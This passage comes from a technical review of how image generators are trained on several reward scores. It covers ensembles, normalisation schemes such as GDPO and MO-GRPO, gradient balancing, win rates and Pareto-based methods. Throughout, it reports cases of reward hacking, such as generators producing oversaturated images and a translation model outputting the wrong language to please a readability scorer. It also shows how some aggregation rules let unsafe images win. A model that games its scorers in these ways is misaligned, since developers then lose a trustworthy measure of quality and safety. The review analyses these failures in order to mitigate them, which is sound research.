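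Differences between generators can create very strong correlations between scores for different criteria. The aesthetics and alignment scores on Qwen-Image-Bench have a correlation of 0.97 across the 19 generators listed by Xu and colleagues, but the LAION aesthetic score and CLIP had a correlation of −0.07 in Jang and colleagues' training data. Reinforcement learning compares several images that one generator made for the same prompt, so a developer should check the correlation between heads on images like those.

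In a study by Mannering and colleagues, raters favoured attractive faces even when asked about image fidelity or quality. This suggests a halo effect, in which appeal raises scores on other criteria. A developer can check each scoring head for the same problem by editing images. If brighter colours raise the fidelity score for prompts that don't mention colour, the fidelity head is partly scoring aesthetics.

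*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compares how ratings of different image attributes correlate for people and for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pair of images had one human rater, who judged it on six attributes and overall. People's overall ratings correlated closely with their ratings of every attribute except whether the requested objects were present. Their ratings of composition and object presence were also correlated. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were almost uncorrelated with one another, while Claude's ratings of aesthetics and anatomy were correlated.

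Parthasarathy and colleagues treat the correlations among people's ratings as the pattern that models should learn. However, we'd expect a halo effect when a single rater answers seven questions about the same pair, so some of those correlations may be errors. GPT-4o's weak correlations between attributes aren't clearly better, because random errors also weaken correlations, and its ratings of the six attributes correlated with people's at only 0.34 to 0.50. On a separate test of whether a rendered human body was anatomically possible, GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time and a human evaluator 78.2%.

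Sharing a network can also make the heads less accurate. Liang and colleagues found that their version with seven separate heads located visual flaws less accurately than a much simpler network did. They suggest that one set of shared features couldn't serve all seven tasks. When they named the task in the prompt, so that the features could change with it, the model did better than the simpler network. Sharing helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where MPS was more accurate than the separately trained models on every criterion, probably because it learned from all the labels at once. Greater accuracy doesn't show that the scores are independent, though. In one of their examples, the aesthetics condition draws the model's attention to the word "pink" and the fidelity condition to "pink suit", so a suit in the wrong colour could lower both scores.

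Clearer instructions to raters can reduce halos in the ratings themselves. ImageReward's raters scored how well the image matched the text, and also gave an overall rating that covered the match, image fidelity and harmlessness together. Jin and colleagues instead gave annotators a written standard for each criterion, with 15 to 20 example images for every mark. A developer could also have different people rate different criteria, so that one person's impression of an image doesn't affect all its marks.

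### Several scorers for one criterion

Using four scorers of prompt fidelity is a different thing from using one scorer for each of four criteria. If several scorers measure the same criterion, averaging them can cancel out their errors. Suppose there are m of them, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is

[m + m(m − 1)r] / m² = r + (1 − r)/m.

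| Correlation between errors | 1 scorer | 4 scorers | 100 scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.505 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.802 |

Averaging four scorers removes three quarters of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 15% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, no number of scorers can remove more than 20%. If true quality and each scorer's error both have a variance of 1, Gao and colleagues' formula gives half a point of quality for each extra point from a single scorer. For each extra point in the average of four, it gives 0.80 points of quality if the errors are independent and 0.54 if their correlation is 0.8.

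Averaging scores for different criteria has no such benefit. If a fidelity scorer overrates an image by one point, the sum of fidelity, aesthetics and safety rises as much as it would for a real one-point gain in fidelity. The aesthetics and safety scores don't measure fidelity, so they can't correct the error. Adding criteria helps when the reward is missing one. A fidelity score would have penalised the picture of a fly with no fly in it, no matter how many aesthetics scorers rated it highly.

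A more cautious option is worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest of several scores for the same criterion, so it misses a flaw only if every scorer does. Suppose each of four scorers has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If they fail independently, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases, but if they share the same weakness, they all miss it one time in ten. Worst-case scoring guards against measurement error, whereas taking the lowest of the fidelity, aesthetics and safety scores prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. A developer can do both by taking the lowest score within each criterion and then the lowest across criteria.

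### Ensembles under strong optimisation

The main early tests of such groups of scorers, called ensembles, used language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues' method of using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained several smaller reward models that differed only in their random starting points, then optimised either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection, this almost eliminated the decline in the large model's score and improved the final result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

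Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Their reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about the outputs of a model trained against them. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately rather than differing only in the final stage of training. But some reward hacking remained, because every member made the same mistake. For instance, all the reward models overrated lists, so models trained to be helpful wrote more and more of their answers as lists.

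The two studies are compatible. Coste's team measured success with the same large reward model that had labelled the training data, so if that model overrated lists, lists would have counted as good answers. An ensemble can correct errors that vary between its members, but not a bias they all learned from the labels.

Image scorers are likely to share many errors. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor all build on CLIP, and Hong and colleagues found that aesthetic, preference and alignment rewards were all insensitive to structural artefacts. In Jang and colleagues' data, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP correlate with one another at 0.42 to 0.47. Those figures can't be used in the formula for r, because they mix agreement about real quality with agreement in error. To estimate r, a developer needs images with trustworthy human ratings to compare the scorers' errors. Disagreement between scorers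 can still serve as a warning, as in GARDO's selective KL penalty.

### Limits on how far to push each score

Another safeguard is to stop raising a score once it no longer reflects quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried this on a small dialogue model with two component rewards. They found the level of each component beyond which a separate measure of quality began to fall, then used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the components' weights during training and hold them near those levels. With fixed weights, quality fell as training went on, and the constraints prevented most of that decline.

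Suppose an image generator's aesthetic score matches people's taste up to 7 out of 10, and higher scores come mainly from oversaturated colours. The developer could hold the average aesthetic score at 7 and use further training to improve fidelity. This requires separate scores, because a cap on a combined score would restrict fidelity and aesthetics together. The developer also needs a trusted measure of quality to decide where to set the cap. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the right caps depend on how the components are correlated, so a cap chosen for one scorer alone may be wrong once another is added to the reward.

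*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) uses a simpler limit to train a system that rewrites prompts for an image generator. An image gets no reward unless its CLIP similarity to the user's original prompt exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, more similarity doesn't increase the reward, and the combined reward depends on how much the rewrite improves the LAION aesthetic score. Training therefore doesn't reward exploiting CLIP's errors beyond the threshold, but the aesthetic score has no similar cap.

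Separate scorers don't prevent reward hacking by themselves. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with three scorers, and when they trained on all 40 denoising steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations. They avoided this by training on only some of the steps, mostly early ones that determine the layout. With that restriction and the other parts of their method, the final generator improved on all five of Qwen-Image-Bench's main criteria. Its rating in a public arena rose from 1115 to 1193, so voters would be expected to prefer it to the earlier version about 61% of the time.

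## Keeping rewards apart during a training step

A developer can score fidelity, aesthetics and safety with three separate heads, but the usual training methods add the scores together just before the generator learns from them. This happens in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where Han found that a penalty could cancel itself out. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a current image generator trained this way on an aesthetic reward and an alignment reward.

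With several rewards, GRPO normally works like this:

1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, for example eight.
2. Each reward model scores every image, and the developer adds up each image's scores.
3. Training subtracts the group's mean total from each image's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call this number the image's advantage.
4. Training makes the denoising steps behind images with positive advantages more likely, and those behind images with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages give larger changes, up to a cap.

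### What the total hides

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO throws away information when it handles several rewards. In their example, a group has two images, and each image is scored 0 or 1 for fidelity and 0 or 1 for safety. If the images' total scores are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are the same, even though the better image now satisfies both criteria instead of one.

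GRPO still ranks the images within each group by their totals, but it loses information about how much more the generator should learn from one prompt than from another. The example is extreme, because in a group of two the advantages are always ±0.707 unless the totals tie, even with a single reward.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that images in the same group with equal total rewards get equal advantages, whichever criteria they scored well on. This is a flaw only if the developer disagrees with how the sum trades one criterion against another, since equal totals are supposed to mean equally good images.

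The reward with the widest spread can also dominate a weighted sum. In this invented group, fidelity runs from 0 to 1 and aesthetics from 1 to 10.

| Image | Fidelity | Aesthetics | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | −1.14 | −0.10 |
| Q | 0.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 | −0.44 | +0.16 |
| R | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 | +0.44 | −0.16 |
| S | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 | +1.14 | +0.10 |

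Aesthetics decides the sign of every advantage from the total, so training favours the two images that miss the prompt.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the paper's simulation, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 respectively. For normally distributed scores, the advantage then has the same sign as the second reward's deviation from its mean for 94% of images, and the same sign as the first's for 56%.

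### Normalising each reward first

GDPO and MO-GRPO subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation for each reward separately before adding the rewards together, not after. In the group with totals 0 and 2, each criterion now contributes ±0.707, so the advantages become ±1.414, twice as large as for totals 0 and 1. In the last column of the table, the top-ranked image is Q, which matches its prompt well and looks slightly better than P. GDPO also rescales the sums across all the prompts in the batch, so that using more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates.

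Liu and colleagues overstate one benefit of GDPO. In their example, two images satisfy only the first of two criteria and a third image satisfies only the second. They say GDPO would give these images non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages would all be zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel.

Both papers' direct comparisons with GRPO use language models or simulations. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scorer gave high scores to text that wasn't Chinese. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

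Besides normalising each reward separately, two other changes reduced reward hacking. When the team added a penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability score, the share fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. Readability had been measured badly, and correcting the scorer removed most of the problem. In another test, the team used older data to fix each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, and saw no reward hacking. They conclude that putting rewards on a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within each group.

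Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. On problems from the AIME competition, it got these results:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
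|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. Changing how the rewards were combined, so that short answers earned nothing unless they were correct, improved accuracy more. Similarly, a developer of an image generator could reward aesthetics only when an image passes a safety check.

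Image-generation researchers also normalise rewards separately. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and Ban and colleagues use a version of GDPO to train the generator itself.

### An exchange rate that nobody chose

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the exchange rates between criteria within a group, just as rescaling by the observed range does. With equal weights, one unit of criterion i becomes worth σⱼ/σᵢ units of criterion j, where σ is a criterion's standard deviation within the group. Dividing the total by a single standard deviation does not change the exchange rates, because it rescales every criterion equally.

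Suppose images C and D from the four-image example form a group of two. C scores 0.85 on both fidelity and aesthetics but 0.2 on safety, while D scores 0.55 on fidelity and aesthetics and 1.0 on safety. If the rewards are simply added, D gets 2.1 and C gets 1.9, so GRPO makes the safe image, D, more likely. If each reward is normalised separately, C gets +0.707 for fidelity, +0.707 for aesthetics and −0.707 for safety. Its total is +0.707, so training makes the unsafe image more likely.

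In this group, a unit of safety is worth 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, units of fidelity. If two other images also differ by 0.3 on fidelity but score 0.98 and 1.00 on safety, a unit of safety is worth 0.3/0.02, or 15, units of fidelity. A unit of safety therefore counts 40 times as much when the difference in harm is trivial as when one image is seriously unsafe.

With two images, separate normalisation amounts to Condorcet's rule, which ignores how far one image leads the other on each reward. Larger groups weaken this effect but don't remove it. In a group of all four images, a unit of safety is worth 0.70 units of fidelity, and C still beats D.

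These rates depend on which images the generator makes for each prompt, and they shift as training changes the generator. No developer chose them as a judgement about safety. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, and give safety versus style as an example.

Ban and colleagues calculate each standard deviation over the whole batch, so the rewards trade off at the same rate for every prompt in a batch. A developer could instead fix the scales once, using a reference set of images, which would keep the rate constant and let people inspect and dispute it. But fixed scales may fit some kinds of prompt badly. Ichihara and colleagues found that reward statistics varied between types of text, which made learning with fixed scales unstable.

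### Balancing the gradients

A reward's gradient is the direction of change in the generator's parameters that raises the reward fastest. Suppose a generator has only two parameters, and the gradients of two rewards are (10, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (9, 1), and a step in that direction lowers the second reward. If we first scale both gradients to length 1, their average is about (0.15, 0.35), and a small step in that direction raises both rewards.

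*MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to images. The method normalises each reward separately, computes one gradient per reward, scales the gradients to equal length and looks for their shortest weighted average. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step along it raises every reward. To save time, the method recalculates the weights only every ten steps and smooths them, so in practice the guarantee is approximate.

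They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards: GenEval, legible text, PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2.1. The aesthetic score in the table wasn't one of them.

| Score | Before training | Weighted sum | Separate normalisation, equal weights | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Legible text | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.53 | 22.64 | 22.62 |
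| CLIP | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.355 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 6.15 | 6.55 | 6.59 |

Separate normalisation alone produced most of the improvement over the weighted sum in PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score, but it lost some accuracy on objects and text. Balancing the gradients restored that accuracy. The CLIP score barely changed from its starting value and ended at 0.286 in the paper's main MARBLE run.

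Twenty people also rated 30 images from each method on a scale from 1 to 5. MARBLE's images averaged 4.41 for quality and 4.63 for matching the prompt, compared with 2.79 and 3.60 for the weighted sum.

The method is sensitive to its settings. When Zhao and colleagues recalculated the weights at every step, PickScore ended at 21.32 and HPSv2.1 at 0.301, about the same as with the weighted sum. Their evidence that the weighted sum works against individual rewards is also limited, because they measured only five batches. In four of them, the weighted sum's update opposed at least one reward's gradient.

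MARBLE's weights also set how much of one reward is traded for another. GenEval's weight often rose to about 0.3, above the equal share of 0.2, while HPSv2.1's stayed below 0.2 for most of training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weights partly reflect how hard each reward is to improve, which is unrelated to how much people care about it.

### Changing the weights during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use gradients to adjust reward weights, but for language models. They take the dot product of each reward's gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and raise the weights of rewards for which the result is large. A reward therefore gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others.

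They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the weight on accuracy. With GRPO, the best versions of the model saved during training averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer. Three sets of fixed weights gave 83.0% to 83.6% accuracy but used at least 831 tokens per answer. The gains were limited for two other models, in which shorter answers were less accurate.

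This rule could undermine safety. With the gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), the dot products are 90 and −8, so the reward that already dominates would gain weight and the conflicting one would lose it. If the second reward were safety, training would reduce its influence because it conflicted with the first.

Lu and colleagues have another method that keeps the developer's weights. It multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model has just reached a new best combination of scores. This doesn't change the exchange rates between scores, but GRPO should cancel the factor, as it cancelled Han's penalty. In their GRPO results with this method, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% with another, which could be chance.

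### Win rates in place of scores

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get advantages of −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16, the same as four images with scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and say it causes reward hacking in image generators. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the pictures became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. Training on UnifiedReward made the pictures unnaturally dark.

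To fix this, they have a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images it beats. UniGenBench, in the table below, is the team's own test of prompt fidelity.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 6.25 |
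| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, even with the same scorer. But most of the gain in fidelity came from using a better judge. The switch to win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and the pairwise judge added another 5.1.

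Small differences between images still count under win rates, because Wang and colleagues divide the win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the best one gets an advantage of 1.43 even when all eight are nearly identical. Win rates do limit the advantage of an outlier, which can reach 2.47 with raw scores when the other seven images score equally.

A simpler option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proposes for image generators. This keeps the trade-offs the developer set between rewards and doesn't magnify small gaps, but a reward with a wide spread can still dominate. When Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling, 0% of the model's outputs followed the required format, compared with 76.3% under ordinary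 GRPO.

The pairwise judge also gives one overall verdict, which mixes the criteria before training starts. A developer could have it compare the images on each criterion and add up the separate win rates, but then beating another image by 0.01 on aesthetics would count as much as beating it by 0.8 on safety.

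## Training toward the Pareto front

Even methods that normalise each reward separately eventually add up the scores or gradients. Other methods use Pareto dominance, which needs no weights. During training, they favour an image over any other image it dominates, but dominance does not rank the remaining pairs. Researchers hope this will lead generators to good compromises that a weighted sum misses.

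### Why no weighted sum picks image D

Image D from the four-image example is a compromise of this kind, and no weights make it the sole winner. It is perfectly safe and scores 0.55 on both fidelity and aesthetics. Images A and B are just as safe, but A scores 0.9 on fidelity and 0.3 on aesthetics, and B scores the reverse. Their average is 0.6 on both, which is higher than D's 0.55. So under any weights, the average of A's and B's combined scores is at least as high as D's, which means that at least one of them matches or beats D. With weights of 0.5 on fidelity, 0.2 on aesthetics and 0.3 on safety, for example, A gets 0.81, B gets 0.63 and D gets 0.685.

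On a graph of fidelity against aesthetics, D lies just below the straight line from A to B. Points with the same weighted sum also form a straight line, and the highest-scoring image is the last one this line touches as it moves outwards. The line can touch the corners of the front but never a dent between them. *Divide and Learn* (2026) states that, in general, a weighted sum can find only points on the convex hull of the front, the outline that a stretched string would make around it.

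A compromise outside the dent can still be hard to find. If D scored 0.61 on both fidelity and aesthetics, and we leave out the unsafe image C, D would win only when fidelity had between 48.3% and 51.7% of the two criteria's combined weight. A developer adjusting the weights by hand could easily skip that range, going straight from A to B, and conclude that nothing lay in between.

The Chebyshev rule can select D. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) credits it to a 1976 paper by Bowman. The rule starts from an ideal point z, usually the best available score on each criterion, and judges an image by its worst weighted shortfall:

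max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ).

The image with the smallest result wins. Here the ideal is 0.9 for fidelity, 0.9 for aesthetics and 1.0 for safety. With equal weights, which the table leaves out because they don't affect the order, the shortfalls are:

| Image | Fidelity | Aesthetics | Safety | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
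| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

*GaussianPSL* (2025) cites a proof that for every point on the front, whatever the front's shape, some set of Chebyshev weights will find it. But the developer still has to choose the weights, and the choice affects safety. The unsafe image C wins whenever safety has less than about 18% of the weight and fidelity and aesthetics share the rest equally. With a weighted sum, that threshold is 24%.

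The rule also scores each image only by its worst shortfall. An image identical to D except for a safety score of 0.9 would tie with D, even though D dominates it. A variant, the augmented Chebyshev rule, adds a small weighted sum to break such ties.

The Chebyshev rule's advantage over a weighted sum matters only if the criteria conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the rule to improve the software around AI agents. Early in one search, its Pareto front had two candidates. By the end, a single candidate was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule, including a weighted sum, would have picked it.

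### Balanced images and balanced averages

A generator that makes A and B equally often averages 0.6 on both fidelity and aesthetics. Its averages dominate those of a generator that always makes D, even though every picture the first generator makes is either ugly or largely off the prompt.

This matters because papers define dominance in different ways. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) compares generators by their average reward on each criterion, so the mixed generator would dominate the one that always makes D. Most of the methods below compare individual images, and in that comparison neither A nor B dominates D.

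The result of the Chebyshev rule also depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging. The mixed generator has a worst shortfall of 0.3 if the rule is applied to the averages, which is better than D's 0.35, but 0.6 if the rule is applied to each image before averaging. A developer who wants every image to be balanced therefore has to apply the rule to each image first.

A user who gets one picture per prompt would probably prefer D. The mixture would suit an app that shows several pictures, if some users want accuracy and others want beauty. But a weighted sum doesn't reliably produce the mixture either, because with equal weights on fidelity and aesthetics, the mixture only ties with always making A or always making B. A KL penalty would break the tie by keeping A and B in their original proportions, which might not be equal.

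### Learning only from images on the front

Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, brought this idea to image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 together with a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. The four rewards measured aesthetics, human preference, prompt fidelity and whether the picture evokes positive emotion. Training works like this:

1. The system adds a marker to the prompt that names one of the four rewards, and generates a batch of images.
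2. It scores every image on all four rewards and finds the images that no other image in the batch dominates.
3. It sets the reward of all the other images to zero, so they have no effect on the generator.
4. It makes the remaining images more likely, in proportion to the reward named in the marker.
5. It repeats this for the other three rewards and adds up the updates.

With batches of 256, about 20% to 30% of the images were non-dominated. We would expect about 17% if the four scores were independent, so the filter removed slightly fewer images than it would have in that case.

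Parrot presents its method as an alternative to choosing weights by hand. But the last step adds the four rewards' updates without weights, so each reward counts in its own raw units. Pareto dominance determines which images the generator learns from, while the rewards' relative scales act as unstated weights that affect how much it learns from each image.

| Version | Prompt fidelity | Aesthetics | Preference | Positive emotion |
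|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Parrot, training the generator only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
| Parrot, with expanded prompts | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

The weighted-sum run used an earlier training method called DPOK and hardly changed the generator, so this comparison can't show how much the Pareto filter contributed. A fairer test removed only the filter. On 1,000 pictures of animals, Parrot balanced fidelity and aesthetics better with the filter than without it.

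Expanding the prompts lowered fidelity to the user's original words by 28% compared with the untrained generator. But in a study with 100 prompts, people chose the full version of Parrot most often on all four criteria, including fidelity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of Parrot's scorers limits how good it can be.

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter to train generators to write legible text in pictures. Its rewards are text accuracy, prompt fidelity and aesthetics, which gave conflicting signals in 50 of 100 training samples. Unlike Parrot, which uses only good examples, POCA also uses bad ones. Within each GRPO group, it keeps the images that no other image dominates and the images that dominate no other. The rest get an advantage of zero.

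Each remaining image still needs a single advantage, so POCA also has to combine the rewards. Fan and colleagues report gains in text accuracy, CLIP and HPS, but they also moved from easy prompts to hard ones during training, so the gains can't all be attributed to the filter.

### Dominance picks the pair, an average sets the target

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team at Google, introduced CaPO in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*. For each reward, CaPO replaces an image's score with its average predicted win rate against the other images for the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula. This puts all the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Each training pair then combines a winner from the upper front, an image that no other image dominates, with a loser from the lower front, an image that dominates no other.

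A winner doesn't have to dominate the loser it is paired with, and the training target is the difference between their win rates averaged over all the rewards. The two steps can disagree, as in this invented group:

| Image | Fidelity win rate | Aesthetics win rate | Average | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.475 | Upper |
| F | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.350 | Lower |
| G | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.650 | Upper |
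| H | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 | Lower |

E dominates F, and G dominates H. If CaPO pairs E as the winner with H as the loser, the target is the difference between their equal-weight average win rates, 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05. Training would then make H slightly more likely relative to E, reversing the preference set by the Pareto front. Win rates are at least easier to compare than raw scores.

CaPO's results with single rewards show why it was designed to combine several. Training SDXL with ordinary DPO on VILA, an aesthetic scorer that ignores the prompt, produced images that beat the original generator's 81.8% of the time on VILA but only 46.4% of the time on VQAScore. CaPO with the same reward reached 83.1% and 49.6%, so it reduced the damage to prompt fidelity but did not improve fidelity over the original generator.

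### Letting the scorers vote

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) chooses the better image of each pair by a majority vote among scorers, such as CLIP, HPS, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor, and uses the result as the label for DPO. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current generator, as GARDO does.

Voting avoids having to compare scores on different scales, but it is Condorcet's rule with equal weights, so the size of a lead doesn't count. With fidelity, aesthetics and safety as the voters, the unsafe image C beats D by two votes to one. If a developer added a safety scorer to the four scorers above, the others could outvote it however harmful the image was. Each of those four is also either CLIP or built on it, so their votes may not be independent. Four voters can also split 2–2, which requires a tie-breaking rule.

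With Stable Diffusion 2.1, BalancedDPO's images beat the original generator's 65.3% of the time on both CLIP and the aesthetic score, 69.3% on PickScore and 62.3% on HPS. The same scorers supplied the votes used in training, so the test can't detect mistakes they share.

### VisionReward's dominance filter

VisionReward combines dominance with its weighted checklist. Xu and colleagues group the questions into dimensions and add up the weighted answers within each. They keep a pair for DPO only if one image scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. They tested this on the video generator CogVideoX-5B against choosing pairs by total score, with about 5,000 pairs for each method. They scored the results with VisionReward itself.

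| Dimension | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Motion | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Keeping shapes intact | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Total, all dimensions | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

About 28% of the pairs in the ordinary run failed the dominance test. Without them, alignment rose instead of falling. Motion still fell, by about half as much, even though no winner had a lower motion score than its loser. Motion also fell in a smaller model, CogVideoX-2B, from 0.047 to 0.036 after training with the filter.

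Ties in the motion score may explain this. Most videos had little motion by this measure, so many winners probably tied with their losers on motion and won by keeping shapes intact, which is easier in a nearly still video. The generator could then learn stillness from these tied pairs. The score also measures only camera motion, because all four questions about moving objects have a weight of zero. So the trained generator may not dominate the original, even if the winner dominates the loser in every training pair.

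The filter has a serious safety gap for images because harm and emotion share a dimension. Evoking a very positive emotion adds more to that dimension's score (0.051) than the whole safety range does (0.027), so a cheerful but seriously harmful image scores higher on "safety" than a completely safe image with less emotional appeal. If the harmful image is at least as good on the other dimensions, the filter accepts it as the winner.

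The video version gives the safety questions no weight, so every video ties on safety and the filter can't reject a harmful winner. A developer could fix both problems by comparing the unweighted safety answers separately from emotion.

### Merging and blending generators

Another approach, rewarded soups (2023), fine-tunes a separate copy of the same generator on each reward and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. For two rewards, the merged generator has the parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The developer can change the balance between the rewards by changing the weights, without retraining.

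In their CaPO paper, Lee and colleagues object that each model being averaged has been trained on a single reward and may already have over-optimised it. Averaging parameters also has no firm theoretical basis, because a network's output isn't a simple sum of its parameters.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, blend the generators' predictions instead. At each denoising step, generator i proposes a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The blend has

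1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ².

A generator with a smaller variance has more influence on the blend. If two generators with equal weights have means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 4, the blend has a mean of 0.2, whereas a simple average of the means would be 0.5.

The formula follows from the solution to training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the original generator's probabilities by an exponential of the expected reward. Adding weighted rewards therefore amounts to multiplying the tuned distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that the blend is exactly optimal for their step-by-step version of the objective, which estimates future reward using the original generator. The proof doesn't cover the usual objective, which depends on the finished image.

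The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts for objects in particular colours, such as a purple dog. The rewards were ImageReward and a rescaled VILA score.

| Weight on ImageReward | Soup: ImageReward | Soup: VILA | Blend: ImageReward | Blend: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | −0.12 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The original generator scored 0.22 and −0.15. The blend dominates the soup at every setting, but it takes 10 seconds per image instead of 5 because it runs both generators.

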